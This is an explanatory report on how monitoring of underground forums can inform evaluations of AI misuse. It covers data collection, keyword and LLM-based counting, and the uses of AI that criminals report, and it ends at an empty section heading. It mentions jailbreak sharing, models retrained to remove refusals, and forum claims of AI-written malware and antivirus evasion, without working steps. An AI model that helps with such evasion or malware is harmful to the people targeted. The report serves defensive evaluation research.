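# Underground forum monitoring as evidence for AI misuse evaluations

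## What is forum monitoring, and what could it tell AI developers?

Forum monitoring means systematically collecting and reading posts from places online where people trade or discuss illegal techniques, tools and services. Police forces and security companies began doing this long before the AI boom, to trace stolen data and get warning of attacks. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, forum members have also discussed AI. They ask for chatbots that will help with fraud, advertise such chatbots, paste in the answers they got and complain when the generated code does not run.

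AI developers have to judge what criminals could do with a model, before they release it and for as long as people use it. They rely partly on misuse evaluations, which test how far an AI system could help someone cause harm, with or without its safeguards. A safeguard is anything that makes misuse harder, such as refusal training, filters, account bans or monitoring. Every misuse evaluation rests on assumptions about what criminals would want, and forums are one of the few places where criminals say what they want unprompted.

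### Where the posts come from and who reads them

An underground forum looks much like any other discussion board, with threads grouped by topic. Some forums are on the open web, where anyone can register. Others are on the dark web, which visitors can reach only through anonymity networks such as Tor. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, analysed both kinds. Their material covers hacking, account theft, video-game cheating, romance scams and manipulating search-engine rankings, and they stress that much of the chatter has nothing to do with crime.

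Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, drew on a collection that ranges from beginners' boards such as HackForums to elite forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They rated 39.9% of the AI conversations they studied as technically unsophisticated and 31.9% as expert, so novices were not the only ones discussing AI.

Chat apps now carry a large share of the traffic. Flare Systems, the security company that supplied Dupont and colleagues with data, was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces in November 2025. It also collected more than 240 million messages from over 87,000 Telegram channels. *Cybercrime moves into the mainstream* (Sandle, 2026) links the move to Telegram to police pressure and a preference for speed and convenience. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some groups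 may have left forums altogether for Discord, Telegram or YouTube. The forums themselves are also unstable. *Darknet forums fragment as observed breach activity rises* (Gibson, 2026) describes rival revivals of BreachForums, a well-known site for leaked data, competing with clones in November 2026, while Russian-speaking members struggled to rebuild the relationships they had formed on two older forums, XSS and RAMP.

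Jailbreak communities overlap with underground forums but are separate from them. A jailbreak is an input meant to get a model to produce output that its developer has trained or set it to refuse, and the people who share and test jailbreaks are often hobbyists with no criminal aim. Material passes between the groups. For example, Dupont and colleagues found that a member of the XSS forum posted a link to an academic paper on a new jailbreaking method within weeks of its appearance.

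The readers of all this have different purposes:

- Academics want to understand how crime changes. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps a research archive called CrimeBB, with more than 100 million posts, which it licenses to other researchers.
- Security companies gather threat intelligence, information about attackers that they sell or build into products. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported on one such account of the dark-web market for AI crime tools, from Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon.
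- Police look for suspects, victims and sites to take down.
- Charities that work against child sexual abuse look for new kinds of abuse image.
- AI companies start from their own usage logs, the records of what users asked a model and what it answered. Those logs end where a criminal downloads a model and runs it at home, and forum talk can fill in some of what happens after that.

These purposes affect what each group publishes. Hughes and colleagues point out that security vendors gain by presenting a small experiment as a major phenomenon. Dupont and colleagues give the example of a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management that claimed 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled, a figure that experienced practitioners quickly debunked.

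### A trade in ready-made services

Judging where AI could help criminals requires knowing how they already work, and most do not build their own tools. Hughes and colleagues trace how this came about. In the 1980s and early 1990s, small groups of skilled enthusiasts wrote their own programs to break into networks. Later, some began selling tools, and because buyers found them hard to use, a side business in customer support developed. Sellers then found they could make more money by running the tools themselves and charging for access. This model, called cybercrime-as-a-service, now has specialists at each step. Some break into computers and sell the access, some rent out networks of infected machines, and others launder the proceeds. In its *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026), Europol, the European Union's police agency, describes the same arrangement for software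 that empties victims' cryptocurrency wallets. Forums connect people in this trade, and Europol reports that newcomers find tutorials, recruiters and advertisements there.

AI has added a product to the underground service trade, the wrapper, which resells access to someone else's model under a new name and interface. More importantly, a beginner who cannot program could already buy a working script or get an old one free, so a chatbot that writes mediocre malware helps only if it is better than those scripts. Hughes and colleagues argue that coding seldom held these businesses back anyway, and that the "boring" work of administration, managing customers and getting money out is harder. Europol's examples from fraud call centres fit this view. Operators there use generative AI to write conversation scripts, and voice bots screen potential victims before a human takes over the call.

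AI can therefore help criminals who never use it themselves. If one competent supplier uses a model to improve a phishing kit, everyone who buys the kit benefits. A test that simulates only beginners would miss this effect.

### What a misuse evaluation has to decide

Evaluators have to decide which harm to test, which kind of user to simulate, which tools that user gets, and what result would matter. Developers often leave the user vague. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve leading AI developers. The start-up Magic described a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Microsoft wrote of a "low-skilled actor", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described nobody. This vagueness also affects scoring, because whether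 one usable answer in a hundred tries counts as a danger depends on how long the attacker would keep trying. Zhang proposes that evaluators fix six attributes of the attacker in advance: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

Hughes and colleagues quote a thread from spring 2025 in which a forum member asks how to get started with AI in a long-established swindle, where the fraudster poses as someone else in sexual chats, using stock pictures and video, and charges for it. Another member replies that some people load a model on their own computer with a profile and a set of images and let it handle the messages, but that a complicated question soon exposes it.

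This exchange bears on each of the evaluator's choices. The harm is money lost through a long conversation, so a test that asks for a single phishing email would not measure it. The person asking is a beginner, but has a community to learn from and ready-made picture packs to buy. The tools should include a model running on the user's own machine, where no provider can ban the account. Based on the reply, the evaluator could measure how long the model can keep up the pretence when the other person becomes suspicious.

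An evaluation result matters only in comparison with the other tools a person could use. The extra ability an AI system gives them over those tools is usually called uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses open documents, search engines and ordinary software as the comparison. Forum posts suggest a more exact comparison for the chat fraudster, namely packs of pre-written messages and the low-paid human "chatters" whom members mention hiring. If the model does no better than those at the same price, it gives the fraudster no meaningful uplift.

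Better messages are also only one way to do more damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks risk down into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In the simplest form one multiplies them:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose 100 fraudsters each approach 1,000 people a month, one approach in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs the victim £5,000. Victims lose £500,000 a month. If a chatbot lets each fraudster approach 3,000 people, but its clumsier messages succeed only once in 1,500 approaches, monthly losses rise to £1 million. An evaluator who graded only the quality of the messages would record this as an improvement in safety.

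The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has run an evaluation close to this example. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) covers romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, which the team chose after consulting police and policy experts. The team simulated a criminal without technical skills, a criminal with technical skills, and an organised group. Each simulated criminal asked each of fourteen models twelve fixed questions, two for each stage of the fraud from planning to scaling up. A grading model then scored the answers from 1 to 6, both for how ready they were to use and for how far they went beyond an expert estimate of what a web search would give.

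Most answers were of little use to a criminal. On readiness for use, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information, and 67.5% were no better than the web-search baseline. Across all models, 5.6% of answers contained material ready for immediate use or better, but the figure was 22.5% for "uncensored" models, those retrained to remove refusals. This gives some weight to Dupont and colleagues' observation that forum members recommend models with fewer restrictions that they can run offline.

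The type of criminal, by contrast, hardly affected the scores. I would not read much into that, because the questions were fixed in advance, so a skilled user could not adapt them when the model did not answer fully.

The test also measured information, in text. Forum members who talk about romance fraud are more often after volume, cloned voices and faked video, and they seldom lack an explanation of how the scam works. MLex, in *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026), noted that the institute had left out agentic tools, which carry out tasks by themselves. Tests of agents, and of models that handle images and sound, are also part of the institute's plans: it advertised for researchers to build them in a blog post, *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*

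### Four grades of evidence

The strength of a forum post as evidence depends on what it is used to show. Writers on AI and crime often fail to distinguish between interest, attempts, sustained use and harm, which differ widely.

Interest means talk, such as questions, speculation and requests. In February 2025 a member of XSS asked for a link to "darkGPT", a chatbot he had heard about but could not find, and another member told him that it sounded like marketing aimed at newcomers. The post shows that one person wanted such a chatbot, but not that darkGPT existed.

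Forum posts can show that someone tried to misuse an AI model. Hughes and colleagues quote a member who, in early 2025, posted a walk-through for using a DeepSeek model to hide malware from Windows' built-in antivirus program. The member wrote that the result "should" work but reported no test. A second member scoffed that malware like this would give threat analysts little to do.

Sustained use means that AI has become part of someone's routine. The closest example in the same material comes from a seller of deepfaked sexual content, who described building up a business over months. He said he had spent his earnings on a computer and software, answered customers in a cloned voice and, when one of them insisted, taken a video call using a false face. His account is detailed and plausible, but self-reported.

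Proving harm requires showing that someone was harmed, which can take a lot of work, as a case that did not involve AI shows. In October 2025, police from four countries, with Europol's support, arrested seven Latvians who had rented out phone numbers to fraudsters. Officers seized about 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards, and investigators connected the service to more than 49 million online accounts and millions of euros in losses. They could not have established those figures by reading forum advertisements.

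Posts rarely show more than interest and attempts, because the people who write them have reasons to mislead. Sellers exaggerate what their products can do. CNews, in *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026), reported in December 2026 that vendors were selling novice criminals ordinary AI models as hacking software, with subscriptions at $20 to $50. Such advertisements are good evidence that sellers expect to find buyers, but poor evidence of what the products can do. People with a method that works have reason to keep quiet, since publicity attracts rivals and police. One forum member observed in 2023 that the successful few avoid attention while some of the mediocre set themselves up as gurus. Dupont and colleagues also warn that government and company analysts pose as members and have to post regularly to keep their cover, so an unknown share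 of any sample comes from these analysts.

Harm is also difficult to trace to a particular model, because the victim is not on the forum. Even when police find a victim, Mai and colleagues note, incident reports rarely record which AI model the offender used. Developers therefore can't learn whether the harm would have happened without their model.

Outside evidence can raise a post to a higher grade. In November 2026, *Cybercrime forums now sell victims' profiles, not just their passwords*, by BagheeraAltered, described a newly advertised service that sells access to data from infected computers. Each computer's data comes with a description of its apparent owner, which buyers can search in plain language. Hudson Rock, a security company, matched several of the records on offer to machines in its own database of infections. This showed that the stolen data were real, which the advertisement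 alone could not have shown. It was still unknown whether anyone had bought a record and used it against the computer's owner.

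## How are forum posts collected and counted?

To measure how much criminals talk about AI, researchers have to get onto a forum, copy its pages, search the copy and decide which results count. Each step affects the final number, and three studies from 2026 made very different choices. Hughes and colleagues started with 808,526 threads from CrimeBB, the Cambridge research archive, cut them to 97,895 and read 3,203 closely. Dupont and colleagues started with 12,707 threads from Flare's commercial platform and kept 163 conversations. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched 373,024 posts and comments on Dread, a dark-web discussion site modelled on Reddit, for 32 AI-related expressions.

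### Getting access and copying the pages

Closed forums, which require an invitation or a fee, are much slower to copy than open ones. For *Crime VIP*, Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2026) copied a closed hacking forum using a single account from an industry partner. With one account, they could not run several crawlers (programs that visit pages and save them) at once, and a ban would have ended the project. They therefore made the crawler browse at the pace of a human reader. The order in which it read posts also mattered, because a member who pages quickly through ten-year-old posts could attract attention.

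The crawl ran from July 2020 to August 2025. It needed several passes because many new posts had appeared by the time the first pass finished. Mischinger and colleagues collected about 1.3 million posts, 72.4% of them in Russian, but their account did not give them access to the forum's restricted sections.

Most academics use a copy of the posts that someone else has collected. The Cambridge archive held 48 million posts from four forums when *CrimeBB* (2018) introduced it. By 2025 it had grown to more than 129 million posts from 40 forums in six languages, according to *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025). The centre now also collects chat messages, and has 14 million from 1,521 cybercrime channels on Telegram and Discord.

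The centre's crawler, CrimeBot, first copies a forum's whole history and then returns for new posts. Its developers have had to adapt it to login pages, CAPTCHAs and the defences of individual sites. It keeps the raw web pages so that the team can extract the text again if the first attempt went wrong. To reduce the risk to researchers, it records where a post contained an image, video or attachment but does not download the file. Someone studying deepfakes in CrimeBB can therefore see that a seller posted a sample, but cannot judge how good it was.

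HackForums makes up a large part of the archive. *Can We Unmask the Underground?* (Hassane Amadou, Fouad and Motii, 2026) used a version in which HackForums accounted for 42.5 million of about 110 million posts. A simple random sample of those posts would be almost 40% HackForums, a site with many beginners. Hughes and colleagues reduce this problem by spreading their random samples across forums and over time.

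Leaked databases are another source. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) uses a leak from the forum nulled.io that includes members' private messages, which an ordinary crawler can't reach. The leak covers January 2015 to May 2016, so it contains nothing about chatbots, but it can help test methods.

Sundriyal and colleagues collected their own data, starting with Dread's main fraud community. They counted how often its members mentioned other communities, took the 20 most-mentioned, and removed general discussion hubs, the customer-support pages of dark-web markets and any community with fewer than 100 posts. That left nine communities, including the original one, on hacking, stolen cards, forged documents, money laundering and similar subjects. Their software then copied everything posted there between February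 2018 and January 2026. The researchers never posted on the forums themselves. By contrast, *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (Bossi, Saccani and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that ask questions on live forums to draw information out.

### Searching for AI

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB for 13 words and phrases. Some were specific, such as "OpenAI", "vibe coding" (having a chatbot write a program from plain-language instructions) and "machine learning". Others were "model", "prompt" and "generative", which also have ordinary meanings. A "model" may be a type of phone or the woman in stolen photographs, and "prompt" appears in "command prompt" and "prompt delivery". Even "Gemini" can refer to a cryptocurrency exchange.

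If a single post matched the search, the researchers kept the whole thread, and if a board's name matched, they kept every thread on it. They kept this surrounding text because a reply such as "it worked for me" makes no sense without the posts above it, and they planned to discard irrelevant threads later. The search returned 808,526 threads.

They then removed every thread that began before November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, which left 97,895. This filter did not remove irrelevant threads, so a 2024 thread about a laptop model would have stayed in. The paper at one point calls the 97,895 threads "AI-relevant", but when the researchers sorted them by subject, only 11 of the 122 subjects they found were about AI. Others included messages welcoming new members. The figure of 97,895 is the number of threads they searched further, and quoting it as the number of AI discussions on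 the forums would be a mistake.

A broad search like this returns a larger share of all relevant items (higher recall), but a smaller share of what it returns is relevant (lower precision). Sundriyal and colleagues favoured precision instead. Their 32 search expressions had to match whole words, and they narrowed ambiguous names, so "github copilot" counted but "copilot" alone did not. They found 1,102 matching posts and comments, or 0.30% of the total.

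This method misses posts that discuss AI without naming it. If someone on Dread asks about ChatGPT and ten others reply "it refused" or "try rewording it", the count rises by one. Hughes and colleagues would have kept all eleven posts as one thread. Some false matches probably remain, since the published list includes "KYC verification", an identity check at banks and exchanges that need not involve AI. Sundriyal and colleagues checked the list by looking at samples of what each term matched, which can reveal false matches but not missed posts. They gave no figure for either.

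Dupont and colleagues searched Flare's platform by asking "How are AI and its malicious uses discussed?" instead of using a list of keywords. The search returned 12,707 threads for January to July 2025. This method can find relevant threads that contain none of the expected words, but outsiders can't easily tell why it returned one thread and left out another. The researchers also acknowledge that it may have missed threads because of slang, especially in languages other than English.

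| Study | Where it searched | How it found AI talk | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | CrimeBB, November 2022 to December 2025 | 13 keywords, keeping whole threads | 97,895 threads, of which 3,203 read closely |
| Dupont and colleagues | Flare's platform, January to July 2025 | One question in ordinary language | 163 conversations, all coded by hand |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | Nine Dread communities, February 2018 to January 2026 | 32 narrow expressions | 1,102 posts and comments, counted by computer |

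Counts of threads, posts and people measure different things. A thread can hold one post or thousands, and one person can write many posts. On Dread, 8.8% of the users wrote 48.4% of everything in the sample. By contrast, the 2,264 messages that Dupont and colleagues kept came from 1,661 people, so most of those people wrote only one or two of them. A rise in AI posts could mean that more people are interested, or that a few enthusiasts are writing more.

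### Deciding what to leave out

Dupont and colleagues went from 12,707 threads to 163, or about 1.3%, by reading short summaries that Flare's AI had written and applying three exclusion rules:

- They left out threads on making pornography or non-consensual intimate images with AI. These came mainly from low-level hacking forums and seemed peripheral to the question of how an innovation spreads among cybercriminals.
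- They left out threads on using AI to make cryptocurrency investments reliably profitable, which looked more like attempts to swindle gullible criminals than real financial modelling.
- They left out long lists of free AI tools, some with as many as 500 entries, because the lists did not discuss whether the tools were any use for crime.

The rules suit that question, but they affect what an AI developer can conclude from the results. The first rule removes a well-documented harm, so its absence from the 163 conversations is not evidence of how common it is. The researchers do not report how many threads each rule removed, and a developer would want to know if sexual images accounted for thousands of them.

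The sample also leans towards certain sites. The conversations came from 21 forums, but XSS alone supplied 49 conversations, and BreachForums, Dread and Exploit.in together supplied another 77. When Dupont and colleagues report the percentage of discussion devoted to jailbreaking, for example, they are describing only the conversations they chose to keep, many of them from these four forums.

### Sorting threads by topic

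No small team can read 97,895 threads, so Hughes and colleagues first sorted them with a topic model, a program that groups similar texts without a list of subjects prepared in advance. It works in several steps:

1. The researchers joined each thread's title and posts into one document.
2. A small language model turned each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Documents with similar meanings get similar numbers.
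3. A clustering program called HDBSCAN looked for groups of at least ten documents whose numbers lay close together. Each group became a topic.
4. Documents that did not fit into any group went into a pile of outliers.
5. The researchers looked through the topics, picked out those about AI and named them.

Latent Dirichlet allocation, an older method, infers topics from which words occur together. It treats every document as a mix of several topics, so it produces no outliers. Hughes and colleagues chose embeddings because embeddings represent a thread better than word counts do. They could also have assigned each outlier to the nearest topic, but that tends to make the topics less coherent.

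The result was tested on six boards devoted to AI, all on one site. The model placed 43.7% of their threads outside every topic, although the boards' names made the subject obvious and nearly every thread should have been assigned to a topic about AI.

Counts based on these topics are therefore too low. Dividing them by 0.563, the share of threads that got a topic, would raise them by a factor of about 1.8. But this assumes that AI threads elsewhere get topics at the same rate as those on the six boards, which nobody has checked. The test also does not show whether the 56.3% that got a topic got the right one.

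Changes over time are more reliable than totals if the share of outliers stays roughly constant, but it may not for new subjects. When a new tool appears, there may be fewer than ten similar threads about it, and these are counted as outliers. A subject could therefore be missing from the charts when an early warning would be most useful. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that new AI topics may end up as outliers, and they relied on close reading to make up for this.

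Preparing the text can also remove evidence. Hassane Amadou and colleagues used the same clustering program to group forum members by what they write about, after replacing links and program code with markers and deleting all non-Latin characters. The deletion does little damage on the three English-language forums they studied, but it would erase almost three quarters of the posts on the closed forum that Mischinger and colleagues copied.

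### Reading and coding by hand

Dupont and colleagues coded all 163 conversations by hand, attaching short labels, or codes, to passages of text. They used sixteen codes, which they grouped into six themes. Many of the codes came from a theory of how innovations spread, which describes how people hear about a new tool, form an opinion, try it and then adopt or reject it. Others came from the conversations themselves. Flare's AI had found, summarised and translated the threads, but the researchers chose not to use it for the coding.

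Two coders closely read 3,203 threads for Hughes and colleagues, developing their list of themes as they read. Of these threads, 300 came from random samples, 300 came from samples spread across the topics, and a language model picked out the other 2,603. One coder also read more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours looking at the copied sites to see the threads as members would.

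Human readers can recognise a joke, a sales pitch or a boast, which is important on forums where people have reasons to mislead. But they are slow, and their findings depend on which threads they are given, four in five of which were chosen by a language model in this case.

### Using a language model to find threads

The model was gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that the researchers could run on their own machines, so that the data never left their control. They asked it to give each thread one of five labels:

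- vibe coding had helped the person overcome a barrier;
- it had changed how they worked;
- they were using it in some other way;
- they were discussing it in general;
- "other".

The model put 95,292 threads (97.3%) under "other" and flagged the remaining 2,603. When the coders read the flagged threads, roughly 80% were relevant to AI and vibe coding. The four finer labels were almost always wrong. For example, a thread labelled as someone overcoming a barrier was usually about something else. The researchers therefore merged the four labels for analysis.

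A simple calculation shows what one can get from these numbers. At 80% precision, about 2,082 of the 2,603 flagged threads are relevant. That is 2.1% of the 97,895. But this counts only the relevant threads that the model found. To estimate how many there are in total, one also needs the recall:

relevant threads = flagged threads × precision ÷ recall

If the model found every relevant thread, the total is 2,082. If it found half, the total is about 4,165, or 4.3% of the sample, and if it found a quarter, about 8,330, or 8.5%. Hughes and colleagues did not report recall, and they describe the 80% as a rough impression. The count also covers mainly AI-assisted coding, which the prompt targeted, so it can't be used to estimate discussion of AI as a whole.

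Recall is hard to measure when relevant items are rare. To estimate it, a researcher would have to read a random sample of the threads the model rejected. Suppose the researcher read 300 of the 95,292 and found three relevant threads, or 1%. That would suggest about 950 missed threads and a recall of 69%. But the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the model could have missed as few as 200 threads or as many as 2,800, and recall could be anywhere from just over 40% to about 90%. Narrowing that range would require reading thousands of threads, which the model was meant to make unnecessary.

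The same rarity explains why a trial run did not reveal the problem with the labels. The researchers tested the prompt on 100 threads, checked the results by hand and found them acceptable. Fewer than five of those threads received either of the two labels the researchers cared about most. Over the full sample, the model used those two labels about once in 280 threads. The researchers noticed how unreliable the labels were only after the model had spent four days classifying every thread.

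### Why the model's choices were misleading

On average, the threads that the model flagged were longer, more detailed and more obviously relevant than the randomly chosen ones. But Hughes and colleagues concluded that, taken alone, the flagged threads gave a "wholly misleading" picture of what forum members were doing.

The team had prompted the model to look for discussions of AI-assisted coding, and it found real ones, but they were fairly few. The random and topic-based samples contained other, far more common uses of language models that did not appear in the flagged threads. If the team had read only those threads, they would have concluded that AI in cybercrime is mostly about coding, because they had searched for coding. They wrote that a language model can largely find only "what you already know to ask for".

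People who design misuse evaluations also risk confirming their own assumptions. A team that worries about malware will search for it, find some long, alarming threads, and take them as confirmation. A random sample will contain mostly irrelevant posts, but it can include topics that nobody thought to search for.

Unfortunately, the random samples contribute little to the study's update. Hughes and colleagues later extended the period to July 2026, which gave them 175,290 threads. They read 575 of these, of which the language model had selected 548. They also drew 100 threads by keyword and 100 by stratified sampling, but by their own totals, at most 27 threads in the final set came only from those two samples. The paper's findings about 2026 therefore depend much more on the model's choices than its findings about earlier years do.

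The researchers expected the objection that a better prompt could have solved the problem. They replied that repeatedly rewording a prompt without knowing why the results change is hard to defend as a method. A set of hand-labelled threads would partly address that concern, because it shows whether a new wording gives better results even if nobody can explain why. They suggest this kind of work for the future. Although it would improve precision and recall on the question asked, it would not show that they should have asked a different question.

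### How accurate are language models on forum text?

Forum posts are hard for software to interpret because they are often short and full of slang, and members sometimes disguise what they mean. Pankow and colleagues report that language tools trained on ordinary text do poorly on them, which is why the Cambridge centre built its own classifiers to label posts by type, intent and kind of crime. Training a classifier in the traditional way is also laborious. *Identification of Malicious Posts on the Dark Web Using Supervised Machine Learning* (2025) describes one that needed 26,575 posts labelled by hand.

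Large language models don't need such training, because the researcher can describe the task to them. In an early test, *The Use of Large Language Models (LLM) for Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)*, Clairoux-Trépanier, Beauchamp and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, more than 700 daily conversations from XSS, Exploit.in and RAMP. The model summarised each conversation and answered questions about it, such as whether someone was selling something or whether the target was a large organisation. Two analysts then checked the answers, which averaged 96.23% accuracy, 90% precision and 88.2% recall.

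The accuracy figure is the least informative of these, as the paper explains. If eight conversations in 500 mention a certain kind of software flaw, a program that always answers "no" is right 98.4% of the time and finds none of them. The averages also hide large differences. The model identified 99.2% of sales but only 67.6% of threats to critical infrastructure such as power or transport, partly because it is unclear what counts as critical infrastructure.

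The test conditions also inflated the model's precision. Some answers were rare, so Clairoux-Trépanier and colleagues added conversations until each yes-or-no question had at least 50 of each answer. Those answers would be rarer on a real forum. When asked whether criminals were already exploiting a flaw, the model found 48 of the 51 true cases and raised 16 false alarms among the 651 others, a precision of 75%. If only 100 of 10,000 conversations were true cases, the same error rates would produce about 94 correct detections and 243 false alarms, and precision would drop to 28%. AI is a rare subject on most forums, so any classifier that searches for it faces this problem.

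Dupont and colleagues cite this test as evidence that Flare's tools are reliable, but it gives limited support for that claim. Clairoux-Trépanier and colleagues, some of whom worked for Flare, tested whether a model could extract facts from conversations it was given. They did not test whether Flare's search finds all the threads on a subject, which is what Dupont and colleagues needed to know. Dupont and colleagues also quote the accuracy and precision but omit the recall, although missed threads were the limitation they were discussing.

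Later tests have used newer models and harder questions. Hoheisel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the opening posts of the nulled.io threads into benign, grey and criminal, where "grey" meant posts that may help someone commit a crime without clearly breaking the law. The model was right on 83% of the 100 posts that four researchers had labelled by hand, with a precision of 84.4%. Because the sample was small, the margin of error on the accuracy is about seven percentage points either way.

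The model also labelled another 100 threads ten times each, and its answers agreed 95% of the time on average. This shows that the model is consistent, but it could be making the same mistakes each time. Only about a quarter of the opening posts on this well-known cybercrime forum were openly criminal, so a post about AI on such a forum isn't necessarily about crime.

Slang lowers the scores further. *IYKYK* (2025) tested language models on the coded language of two extremist communities, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The best model scored 80.0% on posts from an "incel" forum and 64.4% on posts from the white-supremacist site Stormfront. Full instructions helped the models. With example posts added to the prompt, most models found more of the relevant posts but also raised more false alarms, possibly because the examples revealed which site the text came from.

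Posts in other languages can also lose meaning in translation. Mischinger, Hughes and colleagues (2025) compared machine translation tools on underground posts and found that GPT-4 preserved their context most reliably.

All of these models are much less capable than the best ones at the end of 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes. But the strongest models mostly run on their developers' servers, so researchers who want to keep forum data on their own machines, as Hughes and colleagues did, can only use models they can download.

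## What do hackers and fraudsters say they want from AI and use it for?

Forum members mostly describe using AI for dull, repetitive work such as everyday programming, filling websites with text and answering messages. They also talk a lot about AI-written malware, but seldom report that it worked. Hughes and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, members first discussed how good its writing was, how to mass-produce articles with it and whether anyone could detect them. Threads on reselling OpenAI credit and on jailbreaks followed a few months later. Discussion of coding assistants grew later still, and worry about losing jobs to AI rose sharply in 2025.

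Hughes and colleagues report their update to 10 July 2026 separately because many programmers started using new versions of Anthropic's Claude around January 2026. No post proves harm on its own, but for some activities there is evidence of attempts or sustained use as well as interest.

### Ordinary programming

Up to the end of 2025, the satisfied users in Hughes and colleagues' sample were mostly writing everyday software. They used chatbots instead of searching for error messages, checking a cheat sheet or copying code from a website. One member spent an hour trying ten scripts from the internet to sort his email, then asked ChatGPT for one, which worked the first time. Many of the satisfied users' posts were about legitimate jobs or hobbies, so although the posts show sustained use of AI, they don't show sustained use for crime.

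Threads mentioning Claude had increased steadily for years, then rose rapidly in early 2026 as forum members adopted it for coding in large numbers. They mainly used it to write general-purpose code for their illegal businesses, and much less to write attack tools. They also began to complain far more about technical debt, the repair work that builds up when people keep adding to code they don't fully understand. Technical debt takes time to accumulate, so these complaints are good evidence of sustained use.

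Forum members who used AI for coding did not obviously get richer. They announced finished projects and then complained that they could not make money from them. Many members reported falling prices for software work. In a typical thread about personal finances, people mentioned topping up their income from fraud with low-paid manual jobs. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted coding has become a new baseline that gives nobody much advantage.

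A language model searching for AI-assisted coding picked most of the 2026 threads, so they can't show how common such coding was. A separate count is consistent with them, however. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on thousands of posts that the security company Bitsight tracked on 16 forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of vibe coding more than doubled, although elite members use the phrase as an insult for people who rely on AI without understanding the code.

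The University of Edinburgh's press release on the Hughes study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, therefore describes the earlier period better than the later one. By July 2026 AI had made inroads into the coding, but the researchers saw little sign that it had changed how these businesses earned money.

### Malware and break-ins

In posts up to December 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new software flaw or make malware harder to detect. Experienced members often mocked those who posted their attempts. The researchers also found no serious malware on sale with a language model built in, only simple products whose sellers said they had coded them with AI. These findings cover only what forum members had managed and chosen to report, so they don't show what a criminal could do with a current model.

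Some members did claim success. In February 2025, a Dread member quoted by Dupont and colleagues said he had used DeepSeek to build several remote-access trojans, which give an intruder control of someone's computer, and tools for emptying cryptocurrency wallets. Another member, who was sceptical of AI, accepted that AI-written malware had worked in hundreds of cases but said its makers were already skilled.

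Posts from 2026 describe more advanced attempts. Pogorelec reports that one member showed an agent finding a memory flaw in a program and drafting a plan to exploit it. Another reportedly used a browser-controlling agent to break into a company's account on Notion, a document storage service. A confirmed break-in would count as harm, but forum posts alone can't confirm one, so the evidence on malware shows only attempts.

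Interest has also become more organised. The security company BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026), which analysed more than 7,400 posts, found at least seven forums with threads devoted to preparing and carrying out AI-assisted attacks. Hughes and colleagues expected members to collaborate on prompts for writing malware, but saw almost none of this up to the end of 2025. By contrast, researchers at the security company Sophos have seen self-described experienced users share prompt templates, workflows and lessons for malicious scripting. Since January 2026, they have also seen more advertisements seeking specialists who can use AI on others' behalf. The findings may differ because the researchers looked at different sites, or because members' habits changed between the studies.

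### Learning to hack

Uncensored chatbots could in theory tutor would-be hackers, but Hughes and colleagues think people have overstated this risk. They found many requests for free access to such chatbots, and excited posts from people who had got one to discuss forbidden subjects, usually in very general terms, but no significant evidence that beginners had learned to build working tools this way. The evidence therefore mostly shows interest in using AI as a hacking tutor, with a few attempts to do so.

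Their explanation is that newcomers want company and a place in the community as much as they want knowledge. One member, annoyed by chatbot-written replies, wrote, "I come here for human interaction". Dupont and colleagues also found tutorials and discussions of acquiring skills but left them out of their detailed analysis, so their study offers little evidence on whether the lessons worked.

Some forum members try to build a reputation by posting long, bulleted explanations of basic security concepts that a chatbot evidently wrote. Beginners who read these posts may be learning from AI without asking it anything themselves.

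### Spam and search-ranking fraud

In Hughes and colleagues' data, people most often used language models and image generators for get-rich-quick schemes and low-level fraud. In one long-established scheme, people set up websites, use dubious methods to raise their Google rankings, and collect advertising money. Since 2024, they have complained that this income is falling. They blame chatbots, which people now use instead of search engines, and the AI summaries Google puts above its results.

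Many forum members have started using AI to produce more web pages, each of which earns less. One member writes a paragraph and has ChatGPT expand it. Another suggests using a model to turn lists of local businesses into full sentences, which could fill hundreds of pages. Both methods still take a lot of human work, because search engines penalise poor pages. Members also sell AI-written e-books. Such schemes often bring in only a few hundred dollars a week.

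These posts are evidence of sustained use, since members compare results over months and adapt when Google changes its rules. They do not measure harm, which is spread thinly across advertisers, honest websites and people searching for information.

Some members now try to get chatbots to recommend a particular company. In 2025, one claimed to own more than 30% of the sources that ChatGPT used to answer questions in his niche, but said this had brought him no extra visitors.

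### Social-media bots

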